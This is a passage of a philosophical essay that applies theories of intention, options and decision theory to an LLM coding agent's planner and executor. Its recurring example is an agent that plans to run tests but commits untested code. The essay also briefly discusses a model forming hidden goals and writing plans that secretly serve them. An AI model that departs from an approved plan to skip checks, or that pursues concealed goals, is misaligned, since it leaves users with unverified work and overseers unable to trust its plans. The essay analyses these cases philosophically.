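In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the person is guiding it while it happens, not because of the events that led up to it. Guidance need not involve constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene if necessary. Frankfurt contrasts this with the widening of the pupils as the light fades, which some mechanism guides but the person does not.

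On Frankfurt's view, a planner could leave every action to the executor and still guide the agent, provided something was ready to intervene if the agent strayed from the plan. For the parser agent, this depends on whether anything was ready to intervene when it was about to make an untested commit. A model that rereads its plan after every result can at least detect that the tests have not run. If the harness has dropped the plan from the prompt, no part of the agent can intervene to enforce the plan, so the plan no longer guides the agent.

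Frankfurt did not think that guidance requires sophisticated thought. He wrote that a spider walking across a table guides its own legs, unlike a spider whose legs move because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. That leaves room for simple machines to guide what they do. But the spider and the boy are clearly separate, and in a system with a harness, a model and a stored plan, it is less clear which parts make up the agent and which would be controlling it from outside.

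### From worded intentions to motor control

Elisabeth Pacherie, in *The Phenomenology of Action* (2008), divides intentions into three levels.

- A *distal* intention is the outcome of deliberation, often well ahead of time, such as deciding at breakfast to buy coffee on the way to work.
- A *proximal* intention fits the plan to the situation at hand: this café, this counter, now.
- A *motor* intention specifies the movement itself, such as how wide to open the hand around the cup, and adjusts it faster than conscious thought could.

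All three levels can be active during one action. Each higher level sets a more specific task for the level below and monitors the result on its own timescale. For Pacherie, selecting a grip is part of carrying out the decision to buy coffee, so it does not compete with that decision.

This account depends on the levels being connected, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia argued in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014) that it is hard to see how they are. An intention has the form of a thought one could put in a sentence, while a motor representation specifies an outcome in a format suited to controlling the body. The two normally match, and not by coincidence, but ordinary inference can't produce the match because it works between thoughts in the same format. To solve this, they propose that an intention can include an element like the word "this" in "do *this*", with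 the motor representation determining which action "this" refers to.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie replied in *Intentions and Motor Representations* (2017) that saying an intention points at a motor representation does not explain how it comes to point at the right one. They suggest that some action concepts are *executable*, or tied to a motor schema. A motor schema is a stored pattern for a type of movement, and the current situation fills in its details. Someone who can recognize a somersault may still have no executable concept of one, in which case even a sincere intention to turn a somersault will not produce the movement.

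Robots with a high-level and a low-level policy have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe policies that may fail to pick up an unfamiliar object by name but succeed when given its position. These policies can be thought of as having a word without the matching schema. Coding agents mostly avoid the problem because the plan and the command are both text, often from the same model. "Run the tests" is easy to turn into a command, so a difference in format is unlikely to explain why the parser agent didn't do so.

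Whether a lower-level choice is part of the decision or competes with it depends on what the plan had settled. If the plan was to run the tests before committing, and it left open how to run them, then choosing the exact command or running the quick tests first is part of carrying it out. Committing before any tests have run competes with the plan, because it overrides the order the plan had settled. If the plan had not settled the order, the executor's choice was the first decision about it. Some cases will be unclear. An agent that runs only the parser's tests may be filling in a detail or departing from the plan, depending on how much "the tests" was supposed to cover.

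### Does a program make its text an intention?

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) describe a language agent as keeping files of sentences that play the roles of its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The sentences have these roles because the program around the model specifies how the model uses each kind of sentence in working out what to do. On this view, a sentence stored as a plan is a plan because the program has the model use it as one.

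Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent has a written backstory and a growing list of memories. The program feeds the important memories to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. The plan then goes back into memory, where it shapes what the agent does and can change during the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

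Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that we can find out what such an agent plans to do by reading the sentences in its memory. The neural network that wrote those sentences is much harder to understand, but they compare it to the neurons behind a person's planning, which we don't need to understand to explain the person's behaviour. In the terms of the parser example, the plan belongs to the agent, and the network's activity is only the mechanism that produces it. They are more cautious about whether the agent's states are really mental. The version they posted on an AI safety forum said that language agents "have desires and beliefs". The later draft says that the agents function as though they do, and adds that none of its arguments depends on the states being genuine.

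A reader of the forum version objected that the architecture can't guarantee what the text means. BabyAGI, an early language agent with a list of tasks, could be given a function that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it again when the agent retrieves it. The stored English would then be the opposite of what the agent will do. The reply was that every architecture fixes the role of its text in some way. In the altered BabyAGI, "Do not write a poem" is the plan to write a poem, and anyone who knows the architecture can work out the translation.

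That answers the example well, since the reversal is a fixed rule that a programmer can read. It doesn't help much with the parser agent, whose architecture guarantees only that the plan is in the prompt when the model picks an action. How the model uses the plan depends on its training, and may differ between lines of the plan or between short and long sessions. If the model treats "run the tests" as "run the tests unless the fix looks easy", a programmer can't find that rule by reading the harness. The argument works for BDI systems and for executors that must take their next step from the plan. When the harness merely supplies the plan as context, the architecture allows the plan to act as an intention, but experiments have to show whether it does.

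Another comment on the forum was about how much of an agent's beliefs and desires text can capture. People can plan with everything stored in their brains, whether or not it is written down, and the commenter worried that language agents would have only the text. But the model's weights also contain a great deal that nobody has written down. When Liu and colleagues deleted SWE-agent's plan, the agents still followed much of the same workflow, so some of what guided them was not in the file.

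Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a model might develop its own goals and write plans that secretly served them. They thought this unlikely, partly because the model had no information that its outputs were driving an agent's actions. Models in current coding agents do have such information. Codex, for example, gives the model a list of its tools in every prompt.

### Judging by behaviour or by the network

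Besides the architecture, we can look to the philosophy of mind, where Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish two traditions. *Interpretationists* such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them is the best way to explain what it does. *Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor require the system to have internal states that represent things and have the right causal role.

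Coding agents give the interpretationist considerable evidence of intention. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that these agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it, which one would naturally describe as having an intention. But they also list reasons for doubt. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its dispositions come from several layers of training and instruction that may conflict, and small changes in a prompt can change what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious problem, and they leave the question open.

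Not all of these doubts matter equally for intentions. An agent can get its goals from someone else and still form intentions about how to achieve them, as employees do. It can also intend to run the tests without having memory between sessions, because the intention only has to last until the tests have run. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves suggest that each session could count as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Instability *within* a session is harder to dismiss, because intentions are supposed to resist reconsideration.

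Interpretationism also has trouble with cases where an agent's plan and actions differ. It holds that an agent's intentions are whatever best explains its behaviour, but that behaviour includes both writing the plan and skipping the tests, and several explanations fit both.

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks inside the model instead. The abstract of his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, on PhilPeople, describes a comparison of two kinds of internal representation with five properties of intentions, and calls the result mixed. He explained the comparison in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. The five properties are:

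- *directive function*: the state aims to change the world, where a belief aims to match it;
- *distality*: it can concern the distant future as well as the next moment;
- *abstraction*: it can be as vague as "get a well-paid job";
- *commitment*: it settles on one course of action and is stable;
- *planning*: it interacts with other intentions, as in Bratman's account.

One of his candidates is the *function vector*, a pattern of internal activity that represents a kind of task. If a model sees the pairs "rich, poor" and "big, small" and then the word "up", it answers "down". Todd and colleagues found a pattern that helps produce such answers. When they added this pattern to the model's activity as it processed the word "common" without any examples, the model produced "rare".

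The other candidate comes from researchers at Anthropic, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write the next, which ended with "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of that line, and it influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The study was qualitative and covered only this model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) have since proposed much simpler tests for this kind of planning and applied them to rhymes and question answering.

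Williams thinks both candidates do fairly well on distality and abstraction, and that the rhyme case is good evidence of planning. Directive function is less certain. A model produces no output while it is still reading a prompt, so a representation active at that stage may not be directing any. The representation's origin also matters, because training that only rewards predicting existing text may not have selected the representation for driving the model's output, even if it happens to do so.

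Claude's planning least resembles an intention in its commitment to an ending. An intention is supposed to rule out the alternatives. At the end of the first line, however, representations of other possible endings, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them seemed to influence what came next. These representations only make some endings more likely than others, so if Claude writes the couplet ten times, it may not end with the same word every time.

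Bratman describes a person in much the same state, who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets. Trying for both still makes sense, since it improves the chance of hitting one. But the player can't rationally intend to hit both, and has no more reason to intend one than the other. Bratman concludes that a person can aim at something, and let the aim guide what they do, without intending it. The competing rhymes seem closer to these aims than to intentions.

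A written plan has a better claim to being an intention than this internal activity does. Several endings can be active in the network at once, but once the model has written "run the tests", that line is in the prompt and the alternatives are not. The harness then keeps it there from one step to the next. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* describes intentions as storing the results of deliberation for later use, and a plan in the prompt can do that. So the text and the harness may provide some of the stability that Williams finds missing inside the model. The plan still has to govern the later choices, though, and each of those is again a competition among possible outputs.

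Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal states to everyday categories such as intention is too fragile to give the results researchers want unless behaviour grounds it. This criticism applies somewhat less to the rhyme study, because its finding is partly about how the representation affects the output. Williams treats the resemblance to intentions as a matter of degree. In a separate paper on AI-generated art, he and five co-authors are more positive, concluding that three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of an artist may all arise in at least some models.

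### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

A language model computes probabilities for possible next pieces of text, and a sampling step then picks one, often partly at random. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this process involves no choice in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, and that a commitment has to mean something to the agent making it. A thermometer reading of 22°C is "about" the temperature only because people read it that way. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands the commitment and can recognize that they have failed to keep it. Keshet holds that a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading, and that randomness makes them less predictable without making the model their author. Keshet applies the same argument to models that write out several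 lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score and don't recognize any of the lines as a reason.

Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but a random step can be part of a decision. Two friends who toss a coin to pick a restaurant have decided where to eat once they treat the result as settling it. Similarly, sampling the words "run the tests" is not deciding to run them, but those words could then settle what the agent does. Whether they do would still be an open question if the randomness were switched off and the model always took the most likely text.

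One of Keshet's supporting claims is also too strong. He writes that sampling plays no part in training, so the model learns only to continue text that other people wrote. This is true of the first phase of training, but in the later phase that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, people or other AI systems rate the model's own responses, and training makes responses like the better-rated ones more likely. Training therefore selects some of the model's tendencies for what they lead it to produce. This selection bears on the doubt Williams raised about directive function, though it doesn't give the model commitments.

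The main disagreement is over what an intention is. A functionalist would say that any state with the right causal role is an intention, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that no functional organization is enough unless the states mean something to the system itself. If so, no experiment on how plans affect actions could show that an agent intends anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this dispute seems to be an example. But Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility. A developer who wants to know whether an approved plan will govern an agent's commits is asking about the plan's causal role, and the plan might govern them even if the agent could never deserve blame for ignoring it.

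### Systems that only talk

This is harder to apply to a chatbot without tools. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text gives a system a rich enough range of actions to have beliefs and desires, since a person whose whole life took place in text could clearly have both. But a chatbot's stated plans and its actions are then both text. If it writes "I'll give three objections and then answer them" and gives only two, there is a sort of gap between plan and action within a single piece of writing. If it writes "I'll think about it overnight", no later action follows that could match the words. If it writes "I apologize", it performs the apology by writing it.

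According to Williams, philosophers commonly hold that asserting something, such as a plan, requires an intention, for example to get the listener to believe it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires. On their view, a chatbot's "plan" would have no literal meaning, so it would not even be a description. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a competing proposal that a model's words can be meaningful without any psychology behind them, as long as the model belongs to our linguistic community.

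Tools make the distinction between stating and acting much clearer. A commit command is also text that the model writes, but the harness runs it and the project's files change. The line "run the tests" can then match or fail to match what happens outside the conversation, just as a shopping list can match or fail to match what the shopper puts in his basket.

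## Does an agent choose between actions or between decisions?

After the parser agent edits the parser, it seems to choose between two actions, running the tests and committing the change. We could also say that it chooses between two decisions, to run the tests or to commit. These descriptions can lead to different conclusions about what the agent should do, even though they sound interchangeable. They also suggest different places to look for the choice, because commits and test runs happen in the project's files, while decisions happen somewhere inside the agent, perhaps in its planner.

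Decision theory studies how an agent should choose in light of what it believes and wants. Most versions rank the alternatives by *expected utility*. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, writes the expected utility of an alternative $A$ as

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(O_i \mid A)\,U(O_i)$$

where each $O_i$ is a possible outcome and $U(O_i)$ is how much the agent values it. $P(O_i \mid A)$ is the agent's *credence*, or degree of belief, that the outcome will come about given $A$. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A dinner guest has to bring wine without knowing what the hosts are cooking. The guest's credence is 0.6 in chicken, which goes with white, and 0.4 in beef, which goes with red. If the right wine is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, white has an expected utility of 6 and red has 4, so the guest should bring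 white.

The formula can score any statement, including ones nobody could make true. As Hedden points out, "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" would score extremely well, but it isn't something anyone can now choose. Decision theory therefore needs a list of the agent's *options* before it can rank them, and philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list.

### The hiker at the creek

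Hedden is interested in what people ought to do given their beliefs, even if the beliefs are false. Someone who gives a friend with a headache what look like painkillers has acted as they ought to in this sense, even if the pills turn out to be rat poison. This kind of "ought" is supposed to guide people, to provide a fair basis for criticizing them, and to predict what they will do if they are rational. He argues that it can do so only if options meet three conditions:

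- *Ability*: the agent can in fact take the option.
- *Belief*: the agent believes that it can take the option.
- *Same mind, same options*: any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a creek. She can ford it, and doing so would be better than looking for an easier crossing upstream or turning back. But the water is fast and reaches her mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for staying on the bank. So although Jane can ford the creek, fording it is not one of her options.

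If fording the creek were one of Jane's options, the formula would leave out the danger that worries her. Fording a creek means getting to the other side, so given that she fords it, the probability that she tries and the current sweeps her away is zero.

A coding agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the parser tests need a database that may not start, and a failed start would corrupt some of the project's data. If the tests run, the database must have started, so the expected utility of *running the tests* leaves out the risk of corruption, while the expected utility of *deciding to run the tests* includes it.

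Hedden then imagines a twin of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but can't ford the creek. If options were whatever an agent is able to do, Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, though neither can tell which of them she is. If options were whatever an agent believes it can do, an overconfident twin ought to do something impossible. Limiting options to what the agent *knows* it can do doesn't help either, because if both women are confident they can cross, only Jane knows it, and their options would differ again.

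He proposes that options are decisions. Jane and her twin can both decide to ford the creek, or to try to, whatever happens after that. He argues that the decisions a person can make depend only on that person's mental state. On a view he attributes to Bratman, for example, people can make any decision unless they believe they would fail to carry it out. If he is right, decisions meet all three conditions.

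This also allows the theory to take into account the bad consequences of deciding itself. Hedden imagines a churchgoer who would like to stay at home but believes that God punishes people who *decide* to skip church and spares those who forget or sleep through their alarm. Staying at home might have a high expected utility if the churchgoer is likely to oversleep, but deciding to stay at home has a very low one, and the decision seems to be the right thing to assess.

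Two copies of the same model can run on identical prompts, one in a harness that permits the test command and the other in a harness with a filter that will block it. If these agents have beliefs and desires at all, they presumably have the same ones. On Hedden's account, both copies then have the option of deciding to run the tests, but neither has the option of running them. If both decide to run the tests, the copy whose command is blocked has chosen just as well as the copy whose command succeeds.

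He also holds that an agent's options at any moment are only the decisions it can make then, so rationality does not apply to sequences of actions. Suppose that when the parser agent wrote its plan, it decided to test, and that after the edit, it decided to commit. It made two decisions from two separate sets of options. On this view, committing was not a poor choice merely because it departed from the plan, though it may have been one given what the agent believed by that point.

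### Intentions and the android button

The philosopher Adam Bales goes further, arguing that if people form intentions, we don't need a separate category of decisions, because deciding to do something is just forming an intention to do it. An agent's options would then be the intentions it could form. Bales uses this idea to defend *causal decision theory*, which ranks options by what they would bring about. The formula above belongs to the rival theory, *evidential decision theory*, which ranks options by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken them.

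The objection he answers comes from Andy Egan. In Bales's version, which he calls the Blade Runner's Button, Lil lives in a future where androids often commit murder. She has a button that permanently deactivates all androids. She would quite like to deactivate them, but she cares far more about staying alive. She thinks she is probably human, but she knows that humans tend not to press such buttons, while androids are likely to because they have subconscious self-destructive tendencies. If Lil presses the button, she is almost certainly an android and will die. It seems clear that she shouldn't press it.

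Suppose Lil's credence that she is an android is 0.01. Her own death counts as −100, getting rid of the androids counts as 5, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. Pressing the button can't turn her into an android, so causal decision theory uses the same 0.01 whichever option it is assessing:

$$EU(\text{press}) = 0.01 \times (-95) + 0.99 \times 5 = 4$$

Since 4 is more than 0, Lil should press. Evidential decision theory avoids this result because it uses her credence that she is an android *given that she presses*, which is high.

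But if options are intentions, the calculation shows only that Lil should form the *intention* to press. Once she has formed it, she has learned something about herself, because only an android would be likely to press. If her credence that she is an android rises to 0.99, the calculation becomes

$$EU(\text{press}) = 0.99 \times (-95) + 0.01 \times 5 = -94$$

Refraining is still worth 0, so if Lil reconsiders, she will change her mind.

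Bales draws on Richard Holton's development of Bratman's view to answer the separate question of whether she should reconsider. On this account, an intention fixes what an agent will do by default, and the agent does something else only if it reconsiders and revises the intention. Like Bratman, Holton judges reconsideration by the agent's habits, because people rarely consciously decide to reconsider. He thinks many rules of thumb, rather than a single rule, capture the rational habits.

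Bales adds a rule of thumb about stakes. A rational agent reconsiders an intention if keeping it now seems much worse than abandoning it seemed when the agent formed it. If keeping it now seems much less bad than that, the agent sticks to it. If the two seem about equally bad, either response is reasonable.

He illustrates this with a man who resolves before an evening out not to drive home drunk. After a few drinks, the man thinks people exaggerate the danger and sees only the inconvenience of leaving his car. The resolution was meant to avoid a possible death, and he would be dropping it to avoid a nuisance, so he shouldn't reconsider it. But a woman who resolved not to dance while drunk, because it would be embarrassing, might reasonably change her mind if she comes to think that letting go for once would do her good.

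Lil formed her intention to press because the androids would otherwise survive. Now her life is at stake, so she reconsiders and intends to refrain. This new intention gives her reason to think she is human, which may make pressing attractive again. Without a rule about reconsidering, she could go back and forth indefinitely. But she formed the intention to refrain in order to save her life, and keeping it would lose her only the chance to deactivate the androids. So she keeps it and doesn't press.

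Forming an intention only to drop it may seem wasteful. Bales replies that if Lil can foresee dropping it, the first calculation no longer applies, because intending to press wouldn't lead to pressing. She would refrain either way, and forming and then dropping the intention would take some effort. If that effort counts as −1, intending to press is worth −1 and intending to refrain is worth 0, so causal decision theory favours intending to refrain from the start.

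This defence depends on the rule about stakes overriding other plausible rules. Under one such rule, people shouldn't reconsider an intention because of changes they expected when they formed it. Lil expected to think she was an android once she intended to press, so under this rule she should go ahead. Bales answers with the example of a boy who resolves never to date girls, knowing that his feelings will change as he grows up. He should surely reconsider when they do. The example is convincing, but it is only one case, and Bales presents his whole defence as conditional on Bratman's account of intentions.

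Bales's view implies that the parser agent chooses by forming an intention. Writing the plan could have been that choice only if it determined what the agent would do by default. If it did, the rule about stakes helps us assess whether the agent should have dropped the tests. Dropping them could let a broken parser into the project, and keeping them would take a few minutes, so an agent that recognized both facts should have kept to its plan. But if it had discovered that the test script would erase a customer database, it should have reconsidered.

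### Angels, imps and identical minds

Hedden discusses a difficulty for his condition that agents with the same mind have the same options. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who monitors a person's brain and will intervene if the person is about to make a certain decision. Whether the person can make that decision then depends partly on whether a demon is watching, which is not a fact about their mind. Hedden replies that the "ought" of rationality doesn't apply to people in this position.

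Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that this excuses too much. Suppose someone with some savings could decide to invest the money, spend it on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will step in only if the person is about to choose the woodchipper. The person buys lottery tickets, so the angel never does anything. Its presence doesn't excuse wasting the money, so rationality must still apply, even though the angel has removed an option without changing anything in the person's mind.

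Hedden later limited his reply to cases where a demon blocks whichever option looks best. Koon answers with a case where an imp blocks only the decision to invest. Investing looks best and the person can't do it, but it would still be irrational to pass up the lottery tickets and jump into the woodchipper.

The most general form of Koon's argument uses sudden death instead of supernatural beings. For any agent, there could be another in exactly the same mental state who will die in the next instant, perhaps hit by a bus they haven't seen. Deciding takes time, so this duplicate can't make a decision and has no options. If agents in the same mental state have the same options, the original agent has none either. The argument applies to every agent that needs time to act, so it implies that nobody ever has any options. Koon keeps the ability condition, because without it people could be at fault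 for failing to do the impossible, and concludes that we have to give up "same mind, same options" instead.

A defender of Hedden might say that the duplicate was able to decide but ran out of time. But "able" would then no longer mean that the agent could really have done it, which was the reason for requiring ability. The argument is also less far-fetched for software than for people, since a server can lose power while one of two identical copies of an agent is writing its next command. A harness that prevents a model from writing a certain command resembles Frankfurt's demon more closely than a filter that blocks the command afterwards does.

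After dropping the condition, Koon sees little reason to restrict options to decisions. On the alternative account, an option specifies what the agent will do over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty it consciously controls. Setting off for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. Koon admits this gives everyone an enormous number of options, but suspects any sufficiently detailed account would do the same.

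The parser agent has no muscles, so we would need to find its smallest controllable movement, and it is unclear whether a language model has conscious control over anything. If that movement is a piece of text, the agent takes an option with every word it writes, in both the plan and the commands. If it is a whole tool request, the options are the possible next requests, and the choice is the executor's selection of the commit. Either way, a four-step plan is normally too long to be a single option. But Koon allows longer courses of action to count as options if the agent is resolute and its surroundings are stable, so the plan could describe an option for an agent that reliably sticks to its plans.

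A 2026 conference abstract, *Options as mentalia*, proposes much smaller sets of options. It defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that an agent takes to be feasible for itself. Someone deciding where to have dinner chooses among the restaurants that come to mind, not all those in town. On this view, if the parser agent never represented "commit now, without testing" as something it could do, it did not choose that over testing. A written plan is weak evidence of which options the agent represented, since it usually lists only the course the agent settled on.

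### Choices too fine for words

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks that treating options as decisions is on the right track, but that ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. In an example he takes from Jeffrey, an experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect selecting among thousands of ways of holding his joints. The description "He decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them. A list of the exact forces in his joints would pick out one, but he wouldn't recognize it. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one particular list of forces, we would not call him irrational for failing to win it.

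To solve this, Schwarz starts with a robot whose decision module can send a command, $L$, that normally moves the robot left. The robot's model of the world has a label for this command, $L^*$. The label is a bare tag that the robot learns to associate with results, and it doesn't mean "move left" or describe the electrical signal. At first the robot may expect $L^*$ to lead to a move left with probability 0.8 and to no movement with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, both probabilities may change to 0.5.

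Schwarz calls such tags "virtual" option propositions and proposes that we understand all rational choice in terms of them. When the robot chooses, it can be certain that it has selected $L^*$ without being certain of anything in the outside world. Its expectations about $L^*$ include the possibility of failure, so the calculation takes that possibility into account, unlike Jane's.

He notes that researchers in artificial intelligence commonly represent options in roughly this way. In the reinforcement learning formula for skills, for example, $Q(s,k)$ is the value of *calling* skill $k$, and the probabilities of where the skill will end include both failures and successes. A higher level that ranks skills by this formula is comparing calls, which are much closer to decisions than to completed actions.

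For the parser agent, the options would be tags for its *control states*, the internal states through which its beliefs and desires lead to behaviour. The choice is whichever state has this role, whatever text accompanies it. The state that produces the commit request is an obvious candidate. But Schwarz also allows for decisions that immediately produce a commitment, such as deciding in spring to visit Paris in the summer, so writing a plan could involve a choice too.

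The account is hardest to apply to an agent with several layers. Schwarz acknowledges that a hierarchy of control systems seems to be at work when people move their limbs, and that this challenges classical decision theory, which assumes a single point where beliefs and desires turn into action. He adopts what he calls the "lazy response" and treats the hierarchy as machinery for selecting the final motor commands. This simplification is reasonable for a general theory of choice, but it removes the distinction between planner and executor, so it can't describe cases where the two diverge.

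### What the agent can secure from here

The accounts so far make it difficult for a whole course of action to be an option, but the philosopher Douglas Portmore's account makes it easier. In *What Are Our Options?*, he argues that an agent's options at a given time are the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by the agent at that time.

Mullen distinguishes two meanings of "can", which helps explain this. In the *diachronic* sense, a person can do something if they would do it given the right motivation both now and later. In the *synchronic* sense, they can do it only if something they are able to do right now would ensure that it happens. A habitual procrastinator can write a book chapter in the diachronic sense, but may be unable to do anything today that would ensure it gets written. The actions an agent can secure are roughly those they can do in the synchronic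 sense.

People can form an intention right now. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore describes a doctor with two drugs that together will cure her patient, though either one alone will kill him. If she gives him neither, he will live with a painful and incurable condition. The patient is a former lover who jilted her, and she is about to form the intention to kill him by giving him only drug A. If we treat her intention as fixed, she should not give him drug A, because he would get it alone and die. Portmore argues that we shouldn't treat it as fixed, since she has as much control over whether she forms that intention as over whether she gives him drug A. If she formed the intention to cure him, she would give him both drugs. So giving both is an option, and it is what she ought to do.

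What the parser agent can secure depends on how its builders connected the plan to the executor. If a program takes each step from the plan, the agent can secure the whole sequence of editing, testing and committing by adopting the plan. The sequence is then an option at the planning stage, and adopting the plan is the choice. If the plan is only part of the prompt and the executor would commit early regardless of the plan, the agent cannot secure testing when it writes the plan. Testing becomes an option after the edit, when the agent could secure it by requesting the test command, and that is when the agent chooses whether to test.

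Many language agents probably fall in between, because a plan in the prompt may make testing more likely without guaranteeing it. If securing an action means guaranteeing it, then testing isn't an option at the planning stage even when the plan raises its chance from 40% to 90%, although that increase matters a great deal in practice.

### Being certain that one can decide

Mullen agrees with Hedden that options are normally decisions, but sets the stricter condition that the agent must be *certain* it can make them. In his example, two levers each deliver $100 when pulled, but one of them might jam. The expected utility of each option is calculated on the assumption that the lever is pulled, so it is the same for both. Yet anyone would choose the reliable lever, even if the other had only a 1% chance of jamming. The expected utility formula therefore goes wrong whenever there is any doubt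 that the agent can take an option.

Mullen does not think that people always know which decisions they can make. A smoker may be certain that he can decide to quit, but be wrong because he is addicted. So Mullen drops the requirement that the agent be able to take every option, and says instead that rationality requires an agent to do *as much as it can* of its best option. If something would stop a person halfway through pulling the best lever, they ought to try to pull it. If they can't even decide to pull it, there is nothing they ought to do. If testing is best and a filter will block the test command, the parser agent ought to decide to test and get as far as requesting the command.

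A different set of levers shows why he prefers decisions to actions. Harry has to pull one of two levers, and then pull one again. If he pulls the safe lever first, he has to pull it the second time too, and he neither gains nor loses anything. If he pulls the risky lever first, he learns which of two equally likely situations he is in. In the good one, pulling the risky lever again wins $100 and pulling the safe one wins nothing. In the bad one, the risky lever loses $240 and the safe one loses $230. Deciding at the start to pull the risky lever twice has an expected value of

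$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-240) = -70$$

Deciding to pull it once and then do whatever is best comes to −65, so Harry should play safe.

Now suppose Harry is certain that, if he pulls the risky lever first, he will wait until he knows the situation before choosing his second pull. He will then pull the risky lever twice only in the good situation. Given that he pulls it twice, he wins $100, so evidential decision theory gives that pair of *actions* a value of 100. The actions look good only because he would perform them in the good situation and not otherwise.

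Coding agents could be subject to the same illusion. If an agent commits without testing only after it has seen that a fix is trivial, nearly all its untested commits will turn out well, so skipping tests will look safe. Deciding to skip the tests before seeing the fix would be much riskier, even though the actions might be identical.

Mullen has to add a complication for agents that are unsure whether they can make a decision. A hiker may suspect that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to ford a creek. He proposes that her option is then the conditional that she would decide to ford the creek if she were able to. The calculation then takes the demon into account again, but a conditional is an odd thing to choose.

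On this account, the parser agent's options are the decisions it is certain it can make, and it chooses one of them. This seems to require beliefs about its own decision-making, which a language agent may not have. Mullen considers a similar worry about the marksman and is willing to use Schwarz's tags, which stand for decisions, if necessary. An agent could then be certain of a tag without being able to describe the decision it stands for.

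### Deciding to test and writing "run the tests"

Even if options are decisions, it does not follow that the planner makes the agent's choices, although a plan looks like a decision put into words. Hedden declines to commit to any particular theory of what it takes to make a decision. Schwarz identifies decisions by their role in controlling behaviour and does not require them to be conscious or written down. For Mullen, a decision begins a mental state that is directed at an action and typically guides it. None of them offers a way to tell whether a particular piece of text is a decision or results from one.

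Writing a plan is also an action in its own right, and an agent may do it only because a plan was expected. Deciding to write "run the tests" is therefore a different option from deciding to run the tests, and an agent could take one without the other. On the view of decisions that Hedden attributes to Bratman, an agent that believed it would ignore its plan could not make the decision the plan describes. It could still write the plan. (What such an agent *should* choose is a further problem.)

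When the executor selects a command, it is not necessarily making a decision either, since it may only be carrying out what the plan had settled. The theories of options apply equally well whether the agent decided during planning or at the moment of the commit, so we cannot use them to determine when it decided.

To judge whether the parser agent chose well, we first have to know when it chose, and the expected utilities don't contain that information. Before it saw the bug, it had little idea how risky the fix would be, so deciding to test probably had the higher expected utility. After a one-character edit, deciding to commit might have been better.

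## What should a planner choose if it expects not to be obeyed?

If a planner's options are decisions, it can't judge a plan only by how well things would go if the executor carried it out, because the executor may do something else. The expected utility of a decision $d$ therefore has to cover every action $a$ that might follow it:

$$EU(d) = \sum_a P(a \mid d)\,U(a)$$

Take an invented example in which the parser agent's planner has two plans to choose from. The careful plan is to restructure the parser and then test it thoroughly. It is worth 10 if the executor carries it out and −10 if the executor skips the tests, since a restructured but untested parser will probably break something. The modest plan is a small fix, worth 6 if the executor carries it out and 0 if it doesn't. Going by past sessions, the planner expects the executor to follow the careful plan 45% of the time and the modest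 one 95% of the time:

$$EU(\text{careful}) = 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times (-10) = -1$$

$$EU(\text{modest}) = 0.95 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 0 = 5.7$$

So the planner should choose the modest plan, although the careful plan would be better if the executor followed it. If the executor follows the careful plan with probability $p$, that plan's expected value is $20p - 10$, which exceeds the modest plan's 5.7 only when $p$ is above 78.5%. Even if $p$ rose from 45% to 70%, the careful plan's value would be only 4, so the planner should still choose the modest one.

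### Professor Procrastinate

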